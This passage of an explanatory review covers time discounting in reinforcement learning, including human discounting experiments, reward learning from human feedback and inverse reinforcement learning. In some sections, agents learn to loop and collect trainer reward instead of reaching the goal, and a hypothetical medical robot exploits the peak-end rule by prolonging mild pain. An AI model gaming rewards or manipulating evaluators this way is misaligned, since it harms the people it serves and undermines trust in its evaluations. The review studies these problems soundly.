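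Other ways of stating goals also have gaps in what they can express. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 formalisms by the policy orderings they can express. Markov rewards cannot express some orderings that other formalisms can, even when γ is free to vary. The most expressive formalisms can represent almost anything but are probably too hard to optimize in general.

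### Plans that an agent abandons

Exponential discounting has two properties, and other kinds of discounting can have one without the other. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) explains that the weight for a long delay is the product of the weights for its parts, and that the weight depends only on the length of the delay, not on the date. Hyperbolic weights, 1/(1 + kt) for a delay of t, can't have both properties. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* cites evidence that people and animals discount hyperbolically.

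Suppose a person can receive 100 on day 30 or 110 on day 31, and k = 0.2 per day. If the person applies the formula afresh each day, counting the delay from that day, the two rewards have these values:

| Day of judgment | 100 on day 30 | 110 on day 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| 20 | 33.3 | 34.4 |
| 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 29 | 83.3 | 78.6 |
| 30 | 100 | 91.7 |

On day 0 the person plans to wait for the 110, but on day 30 they take the 100. The day-0 ranking is coherent by itself, and it meets the four expected-utility conditions if the person ranks lotteries by expected discounted value. An agent can follow this ranking by keeping the day-0 weights. Those weights are 1/7 for the 100 and 1/7.2 for the 110, so the agent still waits on day 30. They are equivalent to a discount factor that rises from 0.83 on the first day to 0.97 on day 30. This discount factor fits the framework of Bowling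 and colleagues as long as the state includes the date.

These reversals come from reapplying the formula as time passes. Gan and colleagues cite Robert Strotz's 1955 proof that a constant exponential discount is the only one that never leads to them. To keep to its plan, an agent with hyperbolic weights must therefore let its policy depend on the time since the start. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) criticizes the earlier work on hyperbolic agents for overlooking this, and reports that a version with time-dependent policies learned faster and performed better than the earlier method.

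Reversals can do more harm than a loss of 10. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) gives an example of an agent that always looks just two steps ahead and behaves as badly as possible. Such an agent might have an offer that it can cash in once, worth 5 on the first day, 6.67 on the second, 7.5 on the third and so on, always rising but never reaching 10. Each day the agent plans to cash in the next day, when the offer will be worth more, so it never does. An agent with a constant discount of 0.9 cashes in on the third day.

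An agent could instead predict its own reversals. Gan and colleagues study agents whose discount factor changes over time. They treat each time step as a separate player who chooses the best action given what later players will do. A stable solution always exists, but finding one can take exponential time, whereas a problem with a constant discount can be solved in polynomial time.

### Is the person wrong, or the formalism too narrow?

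Some researchers regard a ranking that breaks the axioms as a mistake. Experiments show that people often act irrationally, but Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goal is different from how they pursue it, so someone could have a goal that meets every axiom and still pursue it badly. Pitis similarly attributes people's departures from the axioms to their limited capacity for reasoning.

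The abandoned plan is the best evidence for this view. On day 0, the person would pay up to about 1 to lock in the 110, and on day 30 would pay up to about 8 to undo the lock. Anyone who sold both services would be paid twice, and the person would end up without the lock, just as they started. Bowling and colleagues also argue that what is best after an event shouldn't depend on what would have happened otherwise. A company that caps the average risk of its van trips breaks this rule, because the right speed in rain then depends on how fast the van would have gone on a dry day.

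The opposing argument is that reasonable preferences can violate several of the axioms. For example, a person can reasonably want a plant watered once. Stationarity is especially doubtful. A child may prefer a small cake on a birthday to a large one the day after, but prefer the large cake if both dates move a week later. These preferences violate stationarity, but they never require the child to abandon a plan. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues from a similar case that consistency over time has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none. In the experiments reported in *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015), about a quarter of the people whose choices were consistent over time violated stationarity.

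Combining several people's preferences causes the same problem even if each person discounts exponentially. Suppose a designer averages the discount weights of two people who value the same rewards, one with γ = 0.5 and the other with γ = 0.9. The average weight is multiplied by 0.7 on the first step, 0.76 on the second and nearly 0.9 by the tenth, so no fixed discount matches it. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that a group's preferences can't be stationary unless one member dictates them, but can be consistent over time if they can depend on the date.

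The scope of an axiom is also open to debate. Some algorithms give an agent a bonus for keeping its choices random, which appears to violate independence. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies independence only to chance in the environment, not to the agent's own random choices, and the bonus then follows from the axioms.

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) also describes a rational defense of hyperbolic weights. Suppose a promised reward has a constant risk of disappearing, but the person doesn't know how large the risk is. If the possible risks follow an exponential distribution with a mean of k per day, the chance that the reward survives for t days is exactly 1/(1 + kt).

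This justifies the ranking on day 0 but not the reversal. If the reward is still available on day 30, the risk is probably small, and the person should lower their estimate of it from 0.2 per day to 0.2/7, or about 0.029. Waiting one more day for the 110 is then worth about 107, so the person should keep to the plan.

The axioms therefore don't generally show whether the person or the designer is at fault. If a ranking depends on the date or on earlier events, the designer can usually add that information to the state or let the discount vary. If the person's ranking changes between day 0 and day 30, no reward and discount can agree with both rankings, so the designer has to decide which one the agent should follow.

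## How do people weigh time when they judge or reward behaviour?

A designer who wants a discount factor that matches human preferences can look at how people choose between payments on different dates, how they judge whole sequences of events, or how they reward a program while it learns. A discount factor that fits people's behaviour in one task may be wrong for the others, because time matters differently in each. A person who takes $100 today over $110 next month is impatient for their own money, but a person comparing two recordings of a robot isn't waiting for anything. A trainer who presses a reward key may only mean that the last move was good.

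### Choosing between payments

Most of the evidence on human discounting comes from choices between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) reviewed several decades of this research. In a 1981 experiment by the economist Richard Thaler, people said how much money they would want after a delay instead of $15 now. The table compares their median answers with the predictions of two discounting formulas, each set to match the one-year answer.

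| Delay | Median answer | Exponential discounting | Hyperbolic discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $20 | $16.60 | $17.90 |
| 1 year | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| 10 years | $100 | $2.5 million | $365 |

The one-year answer corresponds to a discount factor of 0.3 per year. If that factor stayed constant, people would want $2.5 million to wait ten years. Hyperbolic weights, 1/(1 + kt) with k = 2.33 per year, come much closer to people's answers, but they still fall too slowly at first and too fast later. Frederick and colleagues report that the hyperbolic formula also fitted better in several direct comparisons. Both people and pigeons have shown the preference reversals described earlier.

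The human reversals don't prove that people would abandon a plan to wait when the time came, because participants answered questions about near and distant rewards in the same session. Across the studies that Frederick and colleagues compared, the average discount factor rose with the length of the delay, as hyperbolic discounting predicts, but the trend vanished when they left out studies with average delays of a year or less.

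Daniel Read's alternative explanation, proposed in 2001, is that people discount an interval more heavily when they consider it in parts. Read measured discounting over 24 months and over each of the three eight-month periods within it. The discount rate was about the same in all three periods, so there was no sign of the decline that hyperbolic discounting requires. But together the three periods implied more discounting than people applied to the 24 months as a whole. For example, if a person applies a factor of 0.8 to each eight-month period, the factor over two years is 0.51, but the same person might apply 0.6 when asked about the two years directly, and no discount function can give both answers.

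Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, asked 13,629 people in 61 countries questions of this kind, with amounts scaled to local incomes. Americans chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. Those who took the $500 were then offered $600 in a year and, if they still refused, $750. A person who turns down even the $750 has an annual discount factor below 0.67, if the value of money is proportional to the amount. The researchers found discounting in every country. On a scale from 0 (always patient) to 19 (never patient), national averages ran from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina, but differences between countries accounted for no more than a fifth of the variation in scores. Discounting was stronger where inflation was high, which is a sensible response to money losing value.

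The same survey tested for four well-known departures from a single fixed discount, and each appeared in 14% to 40% of participants. One is preferring $500 now to $550 in a year, but $550 in two years to $500 in one. Most participants therefore didn't make this switch, which hyperbolic discounting can produce. This is weak evidence against hyperbolic discounting, though, because someone who discounts hyperbolically could still choose the earlier payment every time. All the payments were hypothetical, which Ruggeri and colleagues consider their most important limitation, but they cite evidence that people choose in much the same way when the money is real.

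### What payments reveal about γ

A return applies the same discount to every reward, but people discount money differently depending on the amount and whether it is a gain or a loss. Thaler's participants treated $15 now as equal to $60 in a year, $250 as equal to $350, and $3,000 as equal to $4,000, which implies annual discount factors of 0.25, 0.71 and 0.75. People also discount losses less than gains, and in many studies a substantial share would rather take a loss at once than put it off. For a fixed loss, that preference requires a discount factor above 1, because the loss must count for more when it comes later. Frederick and colleagues list estimates of the annual factor that range from 0 to 1.06.

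Some of this variation belongs in the reward function. Suppose a person is indifferent between $100 this year and $200 next year. If reward is proportional to money, their discount factor is 0.5. But a second $100 usually matters less than the first. If reward is instead the square root of the amount, the payments are worth 10 and 14.1, and the discount factor is 0.71. We can't tell from one choice which reward function is right. In 1996, Gretchen Chapman estimated people's valuations of money separately and found much less discounting after correcting for them. The correction also removed much of the difference in discounting between large and small amounts.

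Uncertainty is another possible cause, since a promised payment may never arrive. Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma offered people in the Netherlands 100 florins immediately or 110 florins in a month, and 82% took the immediate payment. When both payments had only a 50% chance of arriving, the share fell to 39%. Under a fixed discount, the 50% chance would halve the value of both options and leave their order unchanged. One explanation is that an immediate payment is attractive partly because it is certain, and it loses that advantage when both options are uncertain.

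In theory, people's choices about money should reveal the market interest rate and nothing about their patience. A person who can earn 5% at the bank should take $100 now over $104 next year even if they are perfectly patient, because they can turn the $100 into $105. In practice, people demand far more than the market rate to wait, so most of them seem to ignore the interest they could earn.

Even taken at face value, these discount rates would barely affect a short trajectory. One of the highest finite estimates in the review is 55,700% a year. At that rate, a reward one minute away keeps more than 99.99% of its weight. With γ = 0.99 and steps of 100 milliseconds, it keeps 0.24%. Extrapolating from days to seconds is risky, because people may be especially drawn to immediate rewards. Still, studies of payments give a designer no reason to discount a crash that comes a minute into a drive.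 The same caution applies to the hyperbolic agents in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, because the evidence behind them concerns delays that the chooser has to wait through.

### Judging a sequence of events

People's impatience often weakens or reverses when they consider several events together. The economist Ariel Rubinstein asked students to choose between four payments of $997 and four payments of $1,000, each a month later than its counterpart. Only 34% chose the earlier, smaller payments. Two weeks later, Rubinstein offered just the last pair, $997 in November or $1,000 in December, and 54% chose the earlier one. With a constant discount, anyone who prefers the earlier payment in one pair must prefer it in all four.

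In a 1993 study that Frederick and colleagues describe, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked people to plan their Saturday dinners over five weekends. Every dinner was at home unless they planned otherwise.

| Plan | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| A: French restaurant on weekend 1 | 11% |
| B: French restaurant on weekend 3 | 89% |
| C: French restaurant on weekend 1, lobster on weekend 5 | 49% |
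| D: French restaurant on weekend 3, lobster on weekend 5 | 51% |

Let F be the reward for the French dinner and h the reward for eating at home. With a discount of γ per weekend, B's return minus A's is

(h + γ²F) − (F + γ²h) = (γ² − 1)(F − h)

If F is larger than h, B ranks higher only when γ is above 1. The lobster dinner adds the same amount to C and D, so D's return minus C's equals B's return minus A's. Anyone who prefers B to A should therefore prefer D to C, whatever γ is. But 89% chose B and only 51% chose D, so at least 38% chose both B and C. No discount factor above or below 1 fits that pair of choices.

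These people probably wanted to spread out their treats. In another of Loewenstein and Prelec's questions, people imagined having two coupons for expensive dinners. Those who heard nothing about a time limit planned to use them after 3 and 13 weeks. Those who heard that the coupons were valid for two years planned to use them after 8 and 31 weeks. The limit may have made people think of a longer period to fill, since it can't have made them more patient. A reward function could represent this preference for spreading out treats if the state included the time since the last good dinner.

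People also like sequences that improve. Loewenstein and Nachum Sicherman found that most people preferred a salary that rises from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to one that falls from $27,000 to $23,000. The yearly differences, rising minus falling, are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 thousand dollars. They change sign once and add up to zero, so the two salaries tie at γ = 1, the falling one has the higher discounted sum when γ is below 1, and the rising one has the higher sum when γ is above 1. Chapman found that between 82% and 92% of people likewise preferred headaches that gradually eased to headaches that gradually worsened, with the same total pain, over periods from an hour to twenty years.

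A discount factor above 1 would reproduce these rankings by giving the last step of a finite trajectory the most weight. But it would also imply that people want to postpone a single pleasant event for as long as possible, whereas people choosing between two dated rewards usually want the earlier one. It seems more likely that people value improvement for its own sake, in which case the reward for a step should depend on how it compares with earlier steps.

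Frederick and colleagues doubt that such preferences are mistakes. Loewenstein and Sicherman explained to participants that, if they saved enough, they could spend more every year with the falling salary than with the rising one, but most still preferred the rising one. The participants may have doubted that they would save enough, or disliked what a falling salary suggests about a career. People generally don't want to change their answers when researchers point out these patterns, but they often do when shown that they have made an error about probabilities.

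### Remembering how long something lasted

Other experiments test how people judge an experience after it is over. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students put a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds, with the water at 14°C. The long trial began the same way, but the student then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The students later chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

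The students continuously reported their discomfort by turning a dial with a scale from 0 to 14. Their ratings were about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials and fell by an average of 2.65 during the extra 30 seconds of the long trial. Of the 21 students who felt a clear improvement, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. In a repeat without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

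If each second's reward is minus the discomfort, the long trial has all the negative rewards of the short one plus more, so its return is lower at every γ above 0, including values above 1. In an earlier experiment by Carol Varey and Kahneman, people read another person's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes, and judged how bad the whole episode had been. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, even though it only adds another period of discomfort.

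| Way of scoring the episode | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted total | −15 | −19 |
| Return at γ = 0.9 | −13.0 | −15.9 |
| Average per rating | −5 | −4.75 |
| Average of the worst and last ratings | −8 | −6 |

Only the last two rules put the longer episode ahead, and neither involves a discount. Across all the episodes in that experiment, the worst and last ratings together explained 94% of the variation in people's judgments, and adding duration explained only another 3%. Psychologists call the reliance on those two moments the "peak-end rule" and the disregard for length "duration neglect". Patients' memories of a colonoscopy, a bowel examination that took between 4 and 69 minutes, showed the same pattern. The overall judgments of the doctors and nurses who watched also depended mainly on the worst and final moments and were unrelated to duration. The staff's judgments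 are more relevant to judging an agent than most of this research, because the staff were rating someone else's experience.

Later work supports the main finding but also shows its limits. The meta-analysis *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) found that the peak-end effect is large and stronger than the effect of duration. *Mental effort and discomfort* (2018) reports that the average, the peak and the end each helped to predict how people remembered a demanding mental task, while the total did not. According to a summary of earlier research in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026), the effect fades between three and seven weeks after the event. It also seems to depend on the occasion. When people judge a whole ordinary day, the average of their feelings, weighted by how long each lasted,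 predicts best, and the end of the day hardly matters. Back (2025) found that peak and end effects in judgments of well-being vary with the wording of the question.

Kahneman and colleagues regard the choice of the long trial as a mistake. They doubt that anyone who had just finished 60 seconds in cold water would choose 30 more seconds of milder pain over a dry towel. Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer but didn't use that knowledge when they chose.

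An agent could learn to exploit the peak-end rule, people's tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end. If people rank a medical robot's procedures from memory, a robot that adds a few minutes of mild pain at the end could rank above one that stops when the work is done. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (2025) examines the ethics of doctors doing this deliberately. A reward function could reproduce the ranking if the state recorded the worst moment so far, but the designer would first have to decide whether it should.

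### Rewarding a learner step by step

In some systems, a person watches the agent and presses keys to reward or punish it as it acts. The agent's designers must choose how to discount those rewards. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, noticed that earlier projects had used unusually low discount factors, from 0 to 0.9, and that nobody had pointed out or explained the pattern. Another project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead kept 13% of its weight.

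Knox and Stone suspected that the cause was trainers' habit of giving more reward than punishment. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, 16 of 18 trainers gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of training, when the agent was usually at its worst. Knox and Stone found the same in 45 of 46 trainers from their own previous studies. Eight of those trainers gave more reward than punishment even though their agents could not clear ten lines in a game of Tetris.

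In an episodic task, the agent stops receiving reward once it reaches the goal, so mostly positive reward can create loops like the back-and-forth stepping in the earlier grid example. Knox and Stone call these loops positive circuits. Even a large reward for reaching the goal may not prevent them. Suppose a robot can enter the goal for a reward of 10, or walk in a circle where the trainer's rewards average 0.5 per step. Circling forever has a return of 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99, and it ranks above entering the goal once γ exceeds 0.95. At γ = 1 the circle's return is infinite, so no finite reward for reaching the goal can exceed it.

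Their first experiment used mountain car, a standard test in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. In a previous study, 19 people had trained agents on this task by pressing keys worth 1 and −1. The researchers had used each person's key presses to build a reward model, which predicts the reward that person would give for any action in any state. They froze the 19 models and used each as the reward function for new agents at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent trained for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps.

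At γ = 1, the car never reached the top in the last 500 episodes with any of the 19 reward models, which is the worst possible result. The same happened with 18 of them at γ = 0.99. The agents had still learned to collect reward, since with every model they collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Many did well at the task at first and got worse at it as they became better at collecting reward. Knox and Stone watched the agents from five of the models at γ = 1, and all five were going in circles.

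The original trainers, however, had been teaching agents that used γ = 0. Trainers tend to adapt to the learner, so they might have rewarded a more farsighted agent differently. In the second experiment, people therefore trained agents that already used the discount factor being tested. Volunteers recruited online taught a simulated robot to find its way through a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. The robot recalculated its plan about 40 times per move, which kept its behavior close to the best for the current reward model. A poor result could then be attributed to the objective rather than to slow learning.

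Each of the 42 trainers worked with a discount factor (γ) of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, with 7 to 10 trainers per value. Training ended when the robot had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps. Success fell steadily as γ rose. The share of robots that reached the goal all five times was significantly lower at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) and at γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) than at γ = 0, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily be chance.

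Trainers adapted somewhat. All trainers with γ = 0 gave mostly positive reward, while most with 0.99 or 1 gave mostly negative reward. One trainer in the 0.9 group remarked that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. But trainers rarely adapted enough. By the end, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop with a positive total, including half of those from trainers who had mostly punished. In every group, the robots that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than any of the robots that did.

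Knox and Stone caution that different keys, instructions, algorithms or tasks might give different results, and they don't conclude that γ = 0 is always best. A better learning algorithm might also have changed the mountain-car results for discounts strictly between 0 and 1, and the groups in the web experiment were small. The loop explanation has firmer support than any particular value of γ, because the researchers could check each grid model for loops directly.

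The results don't show that the trainers were shortsighted. The researchers had asked them all to get the robot to the goal as fast as possible, so they were supposed to prefer shorter trajectories whatever the discount factor. A trainer who presses the reward key to approve of a move has already taken the future into account, since a good move is one that leads toward the goal. At γ = 0, the agent takes the move that the trainer approves of most. At a high γ, it adds up approvals as though each were a separate benefit, so it ranks a long trajectory with many approved moves above a short one.

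### Letting the task continue

If reaching the goal lowers the return only because it ends the reward, one remedy is to let the reward continue. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) repeated the grid experiment with one change: the robot went back to the start when it reached the goal, and its return included the reward it received afterwards. Suppose the trainer gives 1 for each move along the right route and the circle still averages 0.5. Repeating the route is then worth 100 at γ = 0.99, against 50 for circling, and it ranks higher at every γ below 1. A loop can still be a problem, but only if it earns more per step than the route.

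In an experiment with 107 trainers, robots succeeded about equally often at discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. The rate of complete success was highest at 0.99 and lowest at 1, where the total reward for an endless task is not finite and so cannot be maximized. The link between generous rewards and robots failing the task also disappeared.

A higher discount also helped robots adapt to new situations, which these success rates don't measure. Knox and Stone took the robots that had learned the task and started them from each of ten cells off the best route. Of the 19 trained at γ = 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten. The researchers then blocked the best route near its end. Nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9, one of 12 at γ = 1 and none at lower discounts. A robot with γ = 0 has learned only which moves its trainer liked, so it has no basis for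 choosing another route when those moves are impossible. Robots with different discounts may also have visited different cells during training, which could explain some of the difference.

The remedy depends on good planning. In a large environment, an agent can't recalculate the value of every state between moves, and most algorithms concentrate on states near the agent. When Knox and Stone gave the robot such a planner at γ = 0.99, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250, even though the task was continuing. Their explanation is that unvisited states start with a value of 0, so after some positive reward the familiar states look better, and the robot stays among them. In mountain car, making the task continuing improved the results at every discount factor from 0.3 upward, by about 153 steps per episode at 0.99, but the agents still did worse as γ rose above 0.7.

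Trainers could avoid positive loops by giving only punishment, since the robot would then hurry to the end of the episode. That fails when an episode can also end badly. Knox and Stone added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was, and a robot that receives −1 for every move gets the most reward by jumping into it. In this version, continuing tasks with full planning again did best. Among the episodic robots, those with the weaker planner reached the goal more often than those with the stronger one, probably because they were worse at finding the loops. Knox and Stone recommend a low discount factor for current uses of human reward, but they see continuing tasks with a high discount factor as the more promising direction for research.

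### Comparing two recordings

None of these experiments measures how people weigh time when they choose the better of two recorded trajectories. People choosing between payments are waiting for their own money, and people pressing a key are judging a single move. The judgments of whole sequences come closest, especially those made by the doctors and nurses and by the people who read someone else's discomfort ratings. They suggest that a late event can count for more than an early one, whereas γ below 1 gives later events less weight. But those observers were judging how an experience felt. Someone judging a delivery robot may care mainly about whether the parcel arrived and little about the order of events before that.

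There seem to be no direct tests of how people weigh time when they judge the behavior of artificial agents, even in research from 2024 to 2026. The recent studies of peaks and endings concern well-being and medical visits. The evidence therefore doesn't show that people compare recordings with γ = 1 or any other value, but it also doesn't support the steep discounts common in training. A simple experiment could show people two recordings of a robot that differ only in whether it spills a drink near the beginning or near the end. If γ is below 1, the recording with the late spill has the higher return because the penalty is discounted more, while γ = 1 gives both recordings the same return. A viewer who gives extra weight to endings would prefer the early spill.

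## Can the discount be learned from human preferences along with the reward?

A designer who doesn't know how a person discounts future rewards could try to infer the discount from the person's comparisons between trajectories, as many systems already do for the reward function. Learning both is possible in principle, but it requires comparisons chosen for that purpose, and other features of human judgment can be mistaken for a discount.

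### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The usual method for learning a reward from human preferences follows *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017). A person watches pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the agent and, for each pair, picks the better clip, calls the two equally good or declines to compare them. A neural network called the reward model then learns to give each step a reward that explains these choices.

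The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, links the rewards to the choices. If the rewards in clip A add up to S(A) and those in clip B add up to S(B), then

P(the person picks A) = e^S(A) / (e^S(A) + e^S(B))

If two trajectories have equal reward sums, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A trajectory whose sum is higher by 1 has a 73% probability, and one whose sum is higher by 3 has a 95% probability. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

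Christiano and colleagues sum the rewards in each clip without a discount. They say in a footnote that this could be read as assuming the person doesn't care when things happen within a clip, and that using a discount or inferring the person's own would also be reasonable. But engineers usually train the agent on the fitted reward with γ below 1 to keep learning stable.

Because of this mismatch, a robot can learn behavior that people like less, even when the reward model fits their preferences perfectly. Suppose each clip lasts 50 steps. In one, a robot gives a table a quick wipe on the first step, for a reward of 2. In the other, it fetches a cloth and cleans the table properly on the last step, for a reward of 3. A person who ignores timing picks the proper cleaning 73% of the time, and the reward model learns both rewards correctly. At γ = 0.99, however, the last step has a weight of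 only 0.61, so the proper cleaning has a return of 1.83, compared with 2 for the quick wipe, and the trained robot will choose the quick wipe.

### One discount for fitting and training

One remedy is to include the discount when fitting the reward to human preferences. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give a version of the Bradley-Terry formula in which S is the discounted sum of a clip's rewards. They suspect that learning would benefit from using the person's own discount both to fit the reward and to train the agent.

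Using the same discount to fit the reward and train the agent is not enough if it isn't the person's discount. Suppose the designer of the cleaning robot fits the reward at γ = 0.99, although the person ignores timing. To match the 73%, the fitted reward for proper cleaning has to rise from 3 to 4.91, because the delay multiplies it by 0.61, and 0.61 × 4.91 is about 3. An agent trained at 0.99 then ranks these two clips correctly. But if both jobs happen on the first step, the fitted reward and its discount predict that the person will pick the proper cleaning 95% of the time, when the true figure is still 73%. And if the proper cleaning comes 90 or more steps later than the quick wipe, they rank it lower, while the person still prefers it.

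Knox and colleagues call their guidance speculative. They are skeptical of fixing γ below 1 when fitting the reward, because nobody can observe a person's γ directly and people typically don't discount exponentially. They make an exception for people who have learned to discount exponentially, as some have in finance. They also suggest that a mixture of several exponential discounts, which can approximate hyperbolic weights, might fit comparisons of clips better. In most of their work they set γ to 1, on tasks small enough for the agent to train without a lower discount. For larger tasks, a designer may have to fit the reward with γ at 1 and train the agent with a lower γ, which brings back the problem of compensating for a wrong discount.

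### Comparisons that separate reward size from the discount

The cleaning example also shows why ordinary comparisons don't determine γ. If the quick wipe is worth 2 and the proper cleaning is worth w, a 73% preference for the later job requires only that γ^49 w − 2 = 1. This holds for w = 3 with γ = 1, w = 4.91 with γ = 0.99, and w = 37 with γ = 0.95. Any other comparison of these two jobs with the same delay gives the same equation.

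Comparing the same outcome at different times removes the unknown size. Suppose one clip shows a robot delivering a parcel at once, and another of equal length shows it delivering parcels after delays of 10 and 11 steps. If a delivery is worth x and other steps are worth nothing, the returns are x and x(γ^10 + γ^11). The two late deliveries rank higher when γ^10 + γ^11 is above 1, whatever positive number x is. Repeating the question with longer delays gives a series of thresholds:

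| Delays of the two later deliveries | The two rank above one immediate delivery when γ is above |
|---|---|
| 10 and 11 steps | 0.936 |
| 20 and 21 steps | 0.967 |
| 40 and 41 steps | 0.983 |
| 60 and 61 steps | 0.989 |
| 80 and 81 steps | 0.991 |

A person who picks two deliveries in the first four rows and one in the last has a γ between 0.989 and 0.991. The designer can then use this range to work out the sizes of other rewards. If the same person is indifferent between a delivery now and a repair 50 steps later, the repair is worth between 1.54 and 1.77 deliveries.

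Real people don't answer so consistently, and the designer has to estimate how often they choose each clip. This takes many comparisons when the clips are short. Suppose a delivery is worth 1 and γ is 0.99. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the person picks a delivery over an identical one 20 steps later 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% if γ were 1. The designer needs roughly 950 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. With a delay of 200 steps, the person picks the earlier delivery 70% of the time, and about 45 comparisons are enough.

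Knox and colleagues point out that if people judge clips by the sum of rewards, single-step clips contain no information about γ, because the only reward in the clip has a weight of 1 whatever γ is. Comparisons of single chatbot replies usually have this form.

The bracketing method assumes that a second parcel is worth as much as the first and that the person discounts exponentially. The designer can test the second assumption by moving every delivery in both clips 100 steps later. A fixed discount would leave the order of the clips unchanged, so if the person changes their answer, no single γ fits their preferences. The loss function that Knox and colleagues use already includes γ, so a learner could fit it along with the reward, but the quality of the estimate would depend on how informative the comparisons are.

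### Inferring the discount from choices

A designer could learn from a person's behavior instead of asking for comparisons. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, and economists use a similar method to study decisions such as buying a house. Without further assumptions, behavior in one environment doesn't narrow down γ at all.

This follows from a theorem by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They consider a person whose choices are partly random, modeled as an agent that gets a bonus, with weight λ, for keeping its options open. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the person takes action a in state s. For any γ below 1 and any function v of the state, the reward

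r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

makes the observed behavior optimal. Cao and colleagues treat γ as known, but the formula gives a suitable reward at every γ, so the behavior can't show which one is right. The simplest choice is v = 0. A person who turns left 80% of the time then just likes turning left, and γ drops out of the formula. The same behavior could equally come from someone heading for a distant goal.

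To learn γ, the analyst has to assume something about the reward. Economists often look for a fact that they can assume changes a person's future payoffs but not the current one, and they call this assumption an exclusion restriction. For example, a shopkeeper may hear that the rent will rise next year. Today's profits don't change, so if the shopkeeper starts looking for new premises today, it must be because of the future rent, and the strength of the response depends on γ. The parcel comparisons rely on a similar assumption, that a delivery has the same reward whenever it comes.

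Abbring and Daljord's *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) shows that each such restriction gives an equation in which γ is the only unknown. The equation has finitely many solutions but sometimes more than one, so a single restriction may leave several candidates for γ. This happens for the same reason that rankings can switch back. For example, the earlier path with rewards 0, 6 and −8 has a return of 1 at both γ = 1/4 and γ = 1/2, so a person who values it at 1 could have either discount factor.

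Stronger assumptions about payoffs can narrow the possible values of γ to one. According to the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a 2018 result shows that if a limited set of parameters describes the payoffs, the data generally determine both those parameters and γ. Modeling people who give extra weight to the present requires two discount parameters, one for the step from now to later and another that applies to each further period. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses two exclusion restrictions and choices from different periods to try to identify both parameters.

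Observing behavior for the same reward under two discounts also helps. Behavior under one discount is consistent with many rewards, but Cao and colleagues prove that behavior under two known discount factors determines the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies pairs of experts who differ in their environment, their discount or both. These results assume the discounts are known rather than learning them, though, and a designer will seldom find two people who want exactly the same thing and whose discounts are known.

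### When the assumed discount is slightly wrong

Most methods avoid the problem by assuming a value of γ. But Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a small error in γ can cause a large error in the inferred reward.

Their proof relies on potential-based shaping, which leaves the ordering of policies unchanged at the discount it was built for. Skalse and Abate (2023) had already shown in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the only other changes that preserve this ordering are positive scaling and redistribution of reward among possible next states. Under standard models of behavior, shaping can't be detected from what people do, because adding a shaping term to their reward doesn't change their behavior, whether they choose optimally or with some randomness.

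A small example shows how this leads to errors. A person can go straight to a goal for a reward of 5, or go through a workshop and collect one reward on entering and another on leaving. The table gives the return of the workshop route under two possible reward functions, which differ only by a shaping term designed for a discount factor of 0.99.

| Rewards on the workshop route | Return at γ = 0.99 | Return at γ = 0.98 |
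|---|---|---|
| 0, then 6 | 5.94 | 5.88 |
| −99, then 106 | 5.94 | 4.88 |

If the person's discount is 0.99, they behave the same under both rewards. But at 0.98, the first reward ranks the workshop route above the direct one, while the second ranks it below. A learner that assumes 0.98 receives identical data in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

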